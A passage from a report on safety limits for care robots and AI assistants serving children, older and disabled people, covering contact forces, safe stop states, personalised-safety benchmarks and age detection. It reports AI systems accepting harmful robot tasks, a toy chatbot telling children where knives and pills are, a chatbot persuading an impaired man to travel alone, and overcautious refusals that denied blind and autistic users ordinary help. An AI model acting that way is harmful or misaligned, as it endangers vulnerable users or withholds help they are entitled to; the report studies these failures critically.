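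Assuming a friction coefficient of 0.5, a press of 3 N creates a drag of 1.5 N. Spread over a palm of 50 square centimetres, this drag produces a shear of 0.3 kilopascals (kPa), roughly a hundredth of the limits that engineers use for straps. If a hard seam of half a square centimetre carried all of this drag, the shear would be 30 kPa, close to the limit for long contact, so the design of the hand or cloth can matter more than the total force.

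A dressing robot can apply force through the garment without ever touching the person. The garment also hides the arm from the cameras. If a sleeve catches on a thumb and pulls the hand sideways with 20 N, 0.6 m from the shoulder, the torque on the shoulder is 12 N·m. The same pull close to the shoulder produces hardly any torque. Capping the gripper's force is therefore not enough to protect a stiff or painful shoulder, and the controller also needs to limit how far it moves the arm. When the force rises suddenly, the robot should slacken the cloth before trying again.

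A motion planner that forbids any possible contact would stop the robot whenever the person's next movement was unpredictable. The planner can instead allow a movement if the robot will either avoid contact or keep any impact within the limit for the body part it hits. For a healthy adult and the 10 kg arm in the earlier example, this would let the arm move at up to 0.14 m/s near the face, or about 0.08 m/s if a headrest prevents the head from recoiling.

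### Walking arm in arm with a robot

In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) had a wheeled humanoid lead 24 people aged 68 to 88 along a ten-metre path in a hospital. The participants held the robot's wrist, linked arms with it, rested a forearm on its forearm, or walked beside it without contact. An experimenter walked behind them and steered the robot by remote control at no more than 0.5 m/s.

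Among the 16 people with usable force data, the median contact force was 5.9 N for linked arms, 9.0 N for holding the wrist and 14.3 N for resting the forearm. The highest value was about 20 N. These values are averages over each period of contact, so a brief tug during a stumble could have been much stronger.

Participants rated the forearm position highest, at 8.9 out of 10, and linked arms lowest, at 7.4, with complaints that the robot's arm was rigid and uncomfortable. Walking without contact scored 8.6, slightly above holding the wrist, so the evidence that older people prefer touch is weak. The participants were also healthy and could walk unaided, at 1.16 m/s on average. Leven and colleagues conclude from the low forces that participants treated the robot as a companion and did not use it for support.

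If a 60 kg woman who needs support stumbles and puts a third of her weight on the robot's arm, the force is about 196 N, ten times the highest average in the study. A 40 kg robot like the one in the climbing-child example would start to tip if that load were more than 60 cm from its centre line. An arm that yields at 20 N would keep the robot upright but let her fall.

Sudden braking is dangerous too. If a robot brakes from 0.5 m/s to a stop in 0.15 seconds and the woman's arm has to stop her as well, the pull on her averages 200 N. A steady push of about 29 N was enough to tip the standing woman in the earlier example. Braking over two seconds would reduce the pull to 15 N, but the robot would then travel half a metre before stopping.

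Braking gently for the woman gives a bystander less protection. If the robot's reaction time is 0.1 seconds and a child runs towards it at 1.5 m/s, the separation distance is about 0.46 m for the sudden stop and 3.7 m for the gentle one, before allowances for reach and sensor error. A robot leading a frail person has to detect people much further ahead than one travelling alone, or move more slowly. Warning the person also helps. The robot in the study announced each stop and asked the participant to let go, but someone who depends on its arm should not let go until they have another support.

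### Lifting a person

A lifting robot cannot keep to the force limits for accidental contact. A 60 kg person weighs about 590 N, more than four times the sustained force that the 2016 specification allows on an adult chest. The robot has to spread this load over a large enough area. Two padded arms, each 10 cm wide and supporting a 40 cm width of the body, would press with 7.4 kPa on average, compared with 37 kPa for bars 2 cm wide. The controller also has to keep the person level, because tilting them makes the skin slide or stretch against the supports.

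The user should be able to pause a lift at any time, but a pause leaves them suspended, with continued pressure on their body that someone with a spinal cord injury may not feel. Releasing the motors would be far worse, since a person who drops half a metre lands at 3.1 m/s, the highest speed in the wheelchair crash tests. A lift therefore needs brakes that engage when the power fails and a way for a carer to lower the person by hand.

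### Robots strapped to a limb

Rehabilitation robots move a patient's arm or leg through exercises, sometimes for an hour. Many are exoskeletons, rigid frames that run alongside the limb and attach to it with cuffs. Bessler and colleagues identify five main hazards: pressure, shear, misaligned joints, movement beyond a joint's natural range, and collisions with bystanders.

Some misalignment between an exoskeleton and the leg is unavoidable because the axis of a human knee shifts as it bends, while an exoskeleton's knee is usually a simple hinge. Even a well-fitted frame pulls against the leg at every step, which drags the cuffs along the skin and loads the joint. A patient with altered pain perception may not notice a badly placed cuff. A robot that holds only the foot or hand avoids the misalignment, but it has less control over the limb's other joints and may push one of them too far.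 The therapist can set a narrower range of movement for a patient with stiff joints.

The pain limits for accidental contact are far too high for a cuff. The 2016 specification allows 120 N per square centimetre on the breastbone, which is 1,200 kPa. A cuff squeezing a limb begins to hurt at 16 to 34 kPa in healthy people and at about 10 to 18 kPa in people with chronic pain. Even a steady pressure at half the pain threshold becomes painful within a few minutes.

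Engineers have a threshold curve for shear that falls with time, from about 40–45 kPa after 3 minutes to 25–30 kPa after 23 minutes. ISO adopted it in the 2020 companion report to its personal care standard. The curve is based on friction blisters in human volunteers and on tests with pig skin, which resembles human skin but is considerably thicker. The human tests lasted only a few minutes, so the evidence for longer contact comes from the pig skin tests.

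The experimenters also rubbed the skin with a steel plate. A later check used a cuff, but it measured only the total force, not its distribution. At 25 kPa, the drag limit would be 250 N for an evenly loaded cuff of 100 square centimetres, but 25 N if an edge of 10 square centimetres took the whole load. Bessler and colleagues advise staying clearly below the curve, because even a blister is unacceptable for a patient who may heal poorly. Stiffer skin, common in old age and diabetes, also develops higher shear stress as friction increases.

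The curve also does not show what happens after 23 minutes. It must flatten out at some point, because a straight line through its two ends would reach zero after about an hour, yet people wear shoes and watches all day. These data do not show where it flattens. Until someone measures that, it is safer to take the cuffs off and check the skin before 23 minutes have passed.

### Injuries in gait training

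Stationary gait robots, which move a patient's legs while a harness holds them up, have the largest injury record of the robots in this section. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 studies with 985 participants, nearly all of them patients, and counted at least 169 adverse events, affecting 8 to 13% of participants. More than half were skin or soft-tissue problems, such as redness, bruises, open wounds and discomfort from the harness. Another 40 involved muscles, joints or bones, and 21 were bodily reactions, mostly changes in blood pressure.

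The three severe events were an open skin wound, a tendon injury and a broken shin bone. The patient with the fracture had partial paralysis of the legs and had completed 18 half-hour sessions without any unusual incident. At the start of the 19th, the patient complained of pain near the knee. A scan later showed low bone density, but not low enough to rule out the training. Neither a force limit set for the average patient nor a rule to stop at the first pain would necessarily have prevented this fracture.

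The harness results are relevant to lifting. Every study in which the harness carried more than half of the patient's weight reported adverse events. But most of the harness complaints came from two studies of a device called LokoHelp, in which the harness carried less than 30% of the weight, so its fit probably matters as well as the load.

The rates are hard to compare. LokoHelp had 259 adverse events per 100 users, while another robot, the Gait Trainer, had three. The LokoHelp figure comes from only 22 people, and most of the events were discomfort, which other researchers may not have recorded. The review also left out studies that did not mention adverse events. None of the 14 healthy participants was injured, but they trained for only one day each, so their results are weak evidence about the risk to patients.

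The same risk can also look larger or smaller depending on how a study counts events. In *Safety & efficacy of a robotic hip exoskeleton on outpatient stroke rehabilitation*, 41 people completed 738 sessions, and the device may have caused six adverse events, including one fall. That is about 0.8 events per 100 sessions, but about 15 per 100 people, close to the 17 per 100 people in the gait-robot review. Everyone recovered. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, a review of 38 studies, reports that mild problems are most common when patients start wearing a device or train harder, so the first sessions deserve particular care.

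### Where each task can safely stop

An emergency stop on an industrial machine normally ends by cutting power to the motors. A feeding arm that loses power may lock, holding the fork rigid in the person's mouth, or sag under its own weight. Neither is safe, so a fork that breaks away is useful. A walking exoskeleton that loses power can drop its wearer, so some designs include a "graceful collapse" that lowers the person in a controlled way.

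The table lists a proposed end state for each task, based on the mechanics above. The robot should be able to reach that state after a fault as well as when the user asks to stop.

| Task | Danger of stopping at once | What the user should be able to stop | Safe end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, fork outside the mouth | A spasm may bring the face onto the fork | The approach, by closing the mouth or turning away | Fork well back from the face, no new bite |
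| Feeding, fork inside the mouth | The jaw moves against a rigid fork | Any further push inwards | Fork follows the mouth until it opens, then withdraws |
| Washing | The person is wet, or unsupported on one side | The contact and the water | Hand off the skin, water off, body supported and covered |
| Dressing | The garment traps an arm or covers the face | The pull on the garment | Face clear, cloth slack, gripper open |
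| Walking | The arm jerks the person or gives way | The forward movement | Wheels locked and arm firm until the person has another support |
| Lifting | The person hangs or falls | The upward movement | Person lowered onto a bed or chair |
| Moving a limb | The frame holds a joint at the end of its range | The exercise | Limb supported in mid-range, cuffs open |

Some of these end states need power, so the robot needs a battery or a mechanical backup. A carer must be able to open the cuffs, release the garment or lower the person without the robot's software. In an emergency, the carer will probably press the red button without working out which stage the task has reached, so the button should start the right sequence for that stage. It should never release a person whose weight the robot is holding.

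## Limits on what an AI system says and agrees to do

A home robot can stay within every force and distance limit and still hurt someone by answering a question badly or doing what the person asks. Chatbots, talking toys and many newer robots run on large language models, which produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. A robot can turn that text into actions. The right limits on words and actions depend on the person as much as contact limits do, but they can't be expressed as amounts of force.

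### One question, three people

Suppose someone shows a household robot a packet of 500 mg paracetamol tablets (acetaminophen in the United States) and asks, "Can I take two more of these?" For a healthy 35-year-old woman, the useful answer is the dosage on the packet: two tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in 24 hours. The robot might add that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol.

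Two adult tablets are about four times a normal dose for a four-year-old boy. If he asks a robot how many he can take, it should tell him not to take any, and it should call his mother and find out whether he has already swallowed some. It should not tell him the adult limit, even though that limit is correct, because he might act on it.

The dose limits on the packet may suit the body of a woman with dementia, but she has to remember her last dose to follow them. If she forgets and takes two tablets every two hours from 8 am to 10 pm, she swallows 8 g, twice the daily limit. The robot needs a record of her doses or a carer to ask. Refusing to help would also fail her, because she may be in pain, and telling her to ask her doctor is little help at ten at night.

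A question about reaching a high shelf is easier, because the robot can often do the job itself. It can tell the 35-year-old to use a steady step stool, but it should not tell the boy how to climb up. For the woman with dementia or the neighbour who uses a wheelchair, it can fetch the biscuits. A lecture about falls would only annoy the neighbour. If the item is a packet of tablets, though, fetching it raises the medicine question again.

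### Does knowing the user make an answer safer?

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, define a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. Their example is an answer to a question about how much of the sleeping pill zolpidem would be dangerous. It satisfies most people's curiosity but could help someone with depression attempt suicide.

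The U-SafeBench benchmark (a standard set of test cases) pairs 157 user profiles with 1,507 requests, each of which would be harmful for the user it is paired with. It also includes 429 requests from people with ordinary profiles, such as a healthy man with no criminal record. The safety score is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and the helpfulness score is the share of harmless ones that it fulfils. Across 18 models from 2024 and earlier, safety averaged 18.6% and helpfulness 81.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best safety score, 63.8%, but it refused about three in ten of the harmless requests.

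The models refused 43.1% of the harmful questions, but only 9.9% of the harmful instructions to carry out a task, such as buying alcohol for someone who is pregnant. Robots mostly receive instructions to carry out tasks.

Some models did better when the researchers had them first list what to avoid with the particular user and then answer with that list in view. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety score rose to 83.5%, and its helpfulness also rose slightly. The average for the 15 general-purpose models rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%.

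However, a higher safety score on this test is not always an improvement. One of the "harmful" requests comes from a person with depression who wants to buy the ingredients for a margarita. A shop assistant who turned that customer away would be discriminating against them, but the test counts a model's refusal as safe. The helpfulness score doesn't detect this problem because it covers only users without the condition. A model that refused every request from people with a medical condition or a criminal record, and no requests from anyone else, would score 100% on both safety and helpfulness.

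In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) score answers on sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user's circumstances, rather than treating refusal as the goal. Their benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios about matters such as health, money and relationships. Each model answers a question once without any background and once with details such as the user's age, health and emotional state. With the background, the average score rose from 2.8 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. Part of that gain is built into the scale, since a model can hardly fit an answer to circumstances it hasn't been given. More practically, a system that chose its questions well improved safety scores by up to 31.6% while asking the user only 2.7 questions on average.

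A user's background can also mislead a model. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes a benchmark for assistants that remember earlier conversations, and warns that personal context can make a harmful request look legitimate. For instance, if a robot remembers that a user was once a nurse, it might apply looser limits to her questions about medication doses even though her memory is now failing. It should therefore be easier for a profile to tighten a limit than to loosen one.

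### What the child-safety scores measure

Researchers have built more tests for children than for any other group, and several of them reward refusal. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) has 100 risky prompts for ages 7 to 12 and 100 for ages 13 to 17. The share of answers that human reviewers judged safe ranged from 71.5% for Mistral-7B, a small open model, to 95.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

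The reviewers also graded each answer from 0, a firm refusal with an explanation, to 5, active encouragement of the harm. This is better than just counting refusals, because a child who gets a bare "I can't help with that" may just keep asking. But some of the grades are odd. In one example, a child asks how to skip school without getting caught, and the model replies that school can be stressful and asks whether something is bothering them. This reply counts as evasive and ranks below a bare refusal, though many parents and teachers would prefer it.

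Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025), of Singapore's Government Technology Agency, began *MinorBench* by reading classroom chat logs from pupils using a teaching chatbot, including one set of 26,525 prompts. The pupils had tried out insults, asked about sex, and in one case asked for a list of pornographic websites, which the chatbot supplied. One child wrote, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?"

The team then wrote 299 unsafe or inappropriate questions of the kind children ask and gave them to six models under four standing instructions. The table shows the share of questions the models refused under three of these instructions. The first said only that the model was a teaching assistant for children. The second made it a maths tutor for 12-year-olds and told it not to answer anything irrelevant. The third added a reminder that answers must be safe and appropriate for that age.

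| Model | Assistant for children | Maths tutor, nothing irrelevant | Same, plus age reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.3% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.4% | 76.6% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7% | 96.3% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.4% | 87.3% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.4% | 92.6% | 71.6% |
| R1 Distilled | 6.4% | 22.4% | 19.1% |

Khoo and colleagues are clearly right to conclude that instructions matter a great deal, but the age reminder lowered every model's refusal rate. The refusal rates in the middle column were probably high because the models kept to maths, and the reminder probably led them to engage with some questions more gently. The scoring counts any substantial engagement as unsafe, presumably including a warning never to put a phone in a microwave. A tutor that refused everything except maths would therefore score very well, even though it would not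 answer the child who feels like a mistake.

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) treats refusing a question without offering guidance as a failure. Its test, KIDBench, has 500 questions that a child of 7 to 11 might ask, such as whether it is all right to lie to make someone happy. The 13 models tested included several released in 2026. Another language model scored their answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safe content, suitable language and emotional support.

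When nothing suggested that a child was asking, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. When the wording implied a child, scores rose by 0.89 points on average. When the researchers told the model that it was answering a child aged 7 to 11, scores were 1.67 points above the starting level, and the best model reached 4.98. Newer models can therefore adapt well to a child, provided someone tells them that a child is asking. The low starting scores are less concerning because an answer written for an adult is a reasonable reply to an unknown user.

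When nothing indicated that the user was a child, 83.8% of the answers about self-harm amounted to a refusal without adequate guidance. The team also examined 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing the harm. About a quarter sent the child to a parent or family member without qualification, and only 30.8% explicitly suggested an adult who was not involved. In these cases, the advice to "tell a trusted adult", though usually good for a seven-year-old, may send the child back to the person hurting them.

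Some child-safety risks come from users who want to harm a child. *CAREBench* (2026) separates these cases from those where the user is a vulnerable minor. A gentle explanation suits a vulnerable minor, but the system should refuse a user who wants to harm one. A robot that treats every adult as low-risk would handle such users badly.

### Older users and people with dementia

The closest equivalent for older people is the benchmark in *GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *GrandGuard* lists 50 kinds of risk, based on 25 reported incidents, 1,000 posts from an online forum on elder care and six earlier studies. One example is a request for help repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark, which is riskier for someone unsteady on their feet.

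Ten models received the same 500 risky prompts. An answer counted as safe only if it acknowledged the age-related risk and avoided enabling the harm, either by refusing or by offering a safer alternative. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Met both requirements | Met one | Met neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% | 7.2% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.2% | 30.2% | 13.6% |
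| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 39.6% | 15.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.2% | 54.0% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.6% | 49.2% | 28.2% |

The main finding, that several leading models fail more than half the time, combines dangerous answers with answers that only fail to mention the user's particular vulnerability. Suppose a model tells a man of 82 to switch off the power, wait for daylight and have someone hold the ladder, but does not mention his age. The scoring rules count this sound advice as unsafe, though an 82-year-old who still cycles would probably prefer it to a reminder that he is frail. The last column is a better measure of dangerous answers, but it undercounts them because some answers in the middle column acknowledge the risk and then give the harmful instructions anyway.

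The models often identified a risk but failed to act on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 95.2% of the prompts unsafe when asked to classify them, but answered only 45.0% safely. Adding a separate step that first analysed the risk and then passed guidance to the model raised GPT-5.1's share of safe answers from 56.2% to 91.7%. This resembles the two-step method that In and colleagues tried, and the approach seems to work better on newer models.

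Fan and colleagues warn against assuming that older people are incapable, and recommend treating age as one cue among several. Their comparison of younger and older adults is less careful. It lists fast, independent financial decisions as likely safe for younger adults, but lists "scam susceptibility" for older ones. It also contrasts consensual discussion of sex among younger adults with a risk of coercion among older ones. An assistant that applied this comparison literally would treat it as a warning sign whenever a 70-year-old mentioned a new partner or moved savings.

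There is far less research on dementia. *ADRD-Bench* (2026) has 1,352 questions on Alzheimer's disease and related dementias from existing tests, and 149 new ones based on a care programme. It measures what a model knows about dementia and caregiving. A model could answer every question correctly and still give an unsafe reply to someone with dementia, such as telling a woman who has lost track of how many tablets she has taken that the maximum is eight a day.

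### When the language model controls a robot

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a language model decides what a robot does. In one experiment, two models completed sentences about how a robot should treat people, with a different description of the person each time. When the possible facial expressions included pity, GPT-3.5 chose pity for a blind person, sadness for someone paralysed, and happiness or a neutral face for nearly everyone else. It also assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people as partners in a manufacturing task. Disabled people have described such pity as harmful, and a robot would repeat it every time it met them.

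Small changes in wording also affected the results. The other model, Mistral 7B, selected sadness for an "old" or "elderly" person but not for an "older adult". The wording of a description in a robot's memory, perhaps typed in by a relative years earlier, could therefore change how the robot behaves.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave four chatbots available in December 2023 a list of tasks for a robot and had them mark each task as acceptable or unacceptable. Each chatbot accepted between one and ten of the harmful tasks, and all four accepted taking a mobility aid away from its user. They tended to reject a harmful act when the prompt named it but accept it when the prompt only described it. For example, all four rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

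The mobility-aid task is a hard case because a robot may have an innocent reason to move an aid, such as cleaning the floor under a walking frame. Azeem and colleagues argue that the robot needs the user's permission, since a person without their wheelchair may be unable to leave the room. A workable constraint would require the robot to ask first and put the aid back within reach. This is consistent with treating the aid as part of the user's body when setting distances.

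The researchers ran each version of the test only once on each chatbot, and all four chatbots have since had several successors, so the counts are weak evidence about current models. The researchers also set a strict rule that a system is unsafe if it accepts a single harmful task, though aviation uses similar reasoning for critical parts. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that the researchers called for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

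Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks focus on accidents. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first benchmark, along with a way to generate a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that a robot's model must follow. Software writes the rules from examples of undesirable situations and then amends them, which tends to make them more general. General rules cover more situations, but they can also fail to account for differences between people. For example, the rule "Never hand over a sharp object" would protect a toddler, but it would also prevent the robot from passing a knife to a cook with arthritis.

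The second version, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), includes written scenarios and generated videos based on real hospital reports. The reports come from NEISS, the American system that collects data on injuries treated in emergency departments. A third part uses images to test whether a model stays within its robot's limits, such as a ban on lifting more than 20 kg.

Hospital reports are a good source for this because they usually give the patient's age and describe ordinary accidents that nobody would think to invent. Researchers could use them to test whether a model notices a loose rug as readily for a woman of 82 as a hot pan for a toddler. But the reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often a robot should have gone ahead and helped.

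### Teenagers, companion chatbots and toys

Company rules begin with age limits. Khoo and colleagues note that in 2023, OpenAI's public guidance was that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13 and that users aged 13 to 18 need a parent's consent. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for teenagers to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Under these principles, models should give teenagers more encouragement to seek help offline and should not engage in romantic role-play with them. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, went further and ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025.

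A complete ban is simple, and it is defensible for a product designed to feel like a relationship. But it treats a 17-year-old writing a story with a fictional detective the same as a lonely 12-year-old. California chose a narrower rule for companion chatbots, in force since January 2026. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The word "know" weakens this protection, because an operator that never learns a user's age has fewer obligations.

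Toy makers have no such excuse, since they know that children will use their products. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG reported on Kumma, a talking teddy bear from FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. The bear told testers where to find knives, matches and pills, and discussed sexual topics in detail. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access, and FoloToy temporarily withdrew the bear. The same model could safely have told an adult where people usually keep matches, so the mistake was putting a general-purpose assistant into a children's toy.

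Adults can also be vulnerable to companion chatbots, and a minimum age of 18 would not protect them. Fan and colleagues cite the 2025 death of a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man whom a chatbot "partner" had persuaded to travel alone.

### The European ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal limit that covers both children and older people. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is also to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

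The Commission's guidelines give the example of an AI toy that encourages children to climb furniture and explore high shelves in return for digital rewards. The toy meets all the conditions because it exploits a child's eagerness, changes what the child does, and could cause a bad fall. The maker cannot defend itself by saying that it never intended anyone to climb, because an effect is enough.

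The word "exploits" leaves a large gap, though. A robot that gives the adult paracetamol limit to a woman with dementia has failed to detect her vulnerability, but it has hardly exploited it. A companion app that keeps a confused man talking because long conversations earn money is closer to exploitation, and lawyers could argue about whether it exploited his impairment or his loneliness. The article also doesn't help a disabled person whom a system refuses to help, who would have to rely on equality law.

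### Protection that takes something away

The best-known case of such a refusal involves describing people's faces. In 2023, Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began testing an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe photographs. At first the assistant described what the people in a picture looked like, but that summer it began withholding descriptions of faces on privacy grounds. Jonathan Mosen, a blind user in New Zealand, told the New York Times that he wanted the same access to this information as a sighted person.

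OpenAI had real reasons for caution. A tool that can identify anyone by their face would help stalkers, and some places, including Illinois and the EU, restrict the use of biometric data. But these concerns are about identifying strangers, and they are much weaker reasons not to tell a blind man that his daughter is smiling in her graduation photograph, which everyone else in the room can see. A limit on naming people would have kept most of the protection while withholding far less from blind users.

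Sometimes a system refuses because the user has disclosed a disability. Hoehn, Philippy and Andre (2025), in *On Speakers’ Identities, Autism Self-Disclosures and LLM-Powered Robots*, studied how language models for robots respond when speakers say they are autistic. Some models' safety mechanisms led them to deny service, and the models relied on stereotypes when adapting their replies to neurodivergent people. If saying "I'm autistic" makes a robot less useful, people will stop saying it, and the robot will lack information it might need to help them.

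Refusals can be especially harmful when a person is in distress. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) points out that people who mention suicidal thoughts are typically expressing distress, not asking for help to harm themselves. A model can decline to give a lethal dose and still continue the conversation, as suicide-prevention practice strongly supports. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) also counts a reply that changes the subject as a refusal if it fails to engage with what the person needed. By that measure, giving only a helpline number may count as a refusal.

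The same distinction applies to the question about zolpidem. It is reasonable for an AI system not to tell someone with depression what dose is dangerous. But if it also refused to talk about their sleep, their prescription or why they asked, they would still have the tablets and would have nobody to talk to.

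## How a system can tell who is present

Who a person is affects both the right answer to their question about paracetamol and the right speed for a robot's arm near their head. A system can get this information from what people say about themselves, the place where it works, cameras and other sensors, voices, behaviour over time, or clues in a conversation, but each source misses different people.

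| Source | What it can detect | Whom or what it misses | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration by the user or a carer | Conditions that no sensor can detect, such as fragile bones | Visitors, and people who prefer not to say | The information is false or out of date |
| Setting (nursery, ward, factory) | Who is likely to be there | Exceptions, such as a child visiting a ward | The place is open to the public for a day |
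| Cameras and depth sensors | Height, position, speed, large mobility aids | People behind furniture, thin canes, invisible conditions | A child counts as an adult, or as nobody |
| Voice | Approximate age, some speech impairments | Anyone who is silent | The clip is too short or noisy |
| Behaviour over time | Poor balance, unheard warnings | New visitors, sudden changes | A habit looks like an impairment |
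| Conversation | Details of school, work, health and family | People who say little | A fact about one person becomes attached to another |

### Categories and needs

Most recognition software assigns people to a category, such as "child" or "wheelchair user". Safety constraints depend more directly on characteristics such as poor balance, a head only 90 cm above the floor, or an inability to hear a warning tone. A category is a rough guide to these. A toddler and a ten-year-old are both children, but only the ten-year-old can be expected to understand the warning "mind out".

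A person's mobility aid can be a rough guide to what they can get past. *Passable for Whom?* (Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 135 people with canes, walkers, wheelchairs or mobility scooters, who looked at the same 50 photographs of pavements and said whether they could get past. At least 80% of the people with a given aid agreed in only 36 of 260 combinations of photograph and aid.

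The researchers then predicted people's answers about pavements that were new to their model. They used the Brier score, which measures the error in a forecast's probabilities, so lower is better. Predictions based only on the person's mobility aid scored 0.550, and adding eight of the person's own answers lowered the score to 0.479. Even predictions based on other people's answers about the same photograph, from people with the same aid, were less accurate, at 0.514. The data are opinions about photographs, not records of falls, but they suggest that a system can learn more from a few questions than from a label. A general vision-language model did not benefit similarly, and scored 0.562 with the eight answers in its prompt.

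Some systems already group people by need. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (Ni, Kühnel and Jiang, 2025) describes a traffic light that uses heat-sensing cameras to estimate how long pedestrians need to cross. It adds up to six seconds of green for someone with a wheelchair, crutches, a wheeled walker or a walking stick. For someone with a white cane, it adds up to eight seconds and makes the audible signal louder. People with suitcases, pushchairs or dogs also get extra time, because the system only has to detect that they may be slow.

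Many needs have no visible sign. A camera cannot detect brittle bones, numb feet, blood-thinning medicine, epilepsy or early dementia, and it will usually miss deafness and partial sight. A system can learn about these only if someone mentions them or if they affect what the person does.

### What people declare and where the robot works

A declaration is the best source of information about invisible conditions. The grandmother's daughter can tell the robot about her mother's bone condition when she sets it up. But the entry may be wrong a year later, and it does not cover a neighbour who drops in. People also make false declarations when they gain from them. A child may claim to be 18 to use an app. The pavement survey paid its participants and had to remove 5,239 fraudulent sign-ups.

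The robot also has to match a declaration to the right person in the room. Ni and colleagues describe an earlier traffic-light system that solved this with Bluetooth devices. The local authority issued the devices to disabled people, who carried them, and each device transmitted information about its carrier's disability. This avoids guessing from appearance, but people have to register as disabled and carry a transmitter to get enough time to cross the road.

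A system can use its setting to judge who is likely to be present, without information about individuals. A robot in a nursery can assume that most people it meets are small children, and a robot in a locked factory can assume that almost none are. This method fails when someone unexpected is present, such as a worker's daughter visiting the factory.

### Children whom the cameras miss

Before software can estimate someone's age, it has to detect that a person is there. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images containing 19,524 labelled adults and 591 labelled children. On average, the detectors missed 23.8% of the adults and 43.9% of the children.

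Better detectors missed fewer people but had a larger relative gap between children and adults. Faster R-CNN, one of the two best, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, five times the rate. The researchers left out anyone who was largely hidden or less than 50 pixels tall, so these were also fairly easy cases.

The detectors are now old, but the problem has persisted across several generations. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found higher miss rates for children in all 24 top-performing methods it examined. Both studies suggest that detectors miss children partly because they appear small in the image. Size should matter less indoors, where people are usually closer to the camera. A child one metre tall, standing 3 m from a camera with a 90-degree view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, is about 320 pixels high.

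Furniture is probably a bigger problem in a home. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, found that hiding a pedestrian's lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body, and a coffee table hides that part of a child. Developers may not notice that a system detects children less reliably, because standard image collections lack age labels (*LTV-YOLO*, 2026).

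Failing to detect a child is more dangerous than mistaking the child for an adult, because the robot keeps no distance from a person it has not detected. A depth sensor that makes the robot stop for any solid object, recognised or not, provides a backup.

### Estimating age from a face

The American standards institute NIST has tested algorithms that estimate a person's age from a photo of their face. In 2014, the best one was wrong by 4.3 years on average. In 2024, NIST tested six new ones. Their average errors for people aged 13 to 16 ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. The algorithms also wrongly placed between 5.5% and 23.1% of children under 13 in the 13-to-16 group. NIST saw "room for improvement across the board".

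Progress since then has been quick. In October 2024, an algorithm from the British company Yoti had an average error of 1.88 years for ages 13 to 16, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. It still placed 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12 in the wrong age group, and it recognised only 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds as being in that age range.

An error of two years in estimating age is serious for a website with a minimum age of 13, but hardly matters for a robot that has to tell a four-year-old from his mother. The robot's problem is getting a detailed enough picture of the face. NIST now reports errors by the number of pixels between the pupils, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. A small child's pupils are about 5 cm apart, which in the camera described above is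 120 pixels at 40 cm, roughly selfie distance, but only 16 pixels at 3 m.

Nowak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour*, tested age estimation in conditions closer to a robot's. Widely used open-source tools were wrong by 18.7 to 22.9 years on children's faces, while a model trained specially for ages 0 to 12 was wrong by only 1.9 years. But in a 17-day trial with six cameras on a farm in Zimbabwe, face-based estimation still did not work for children under seven, and camera position mattered more than model quality. Face-based estimation is therefore unreliable for the age group that most needs a different constraint profile.

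### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

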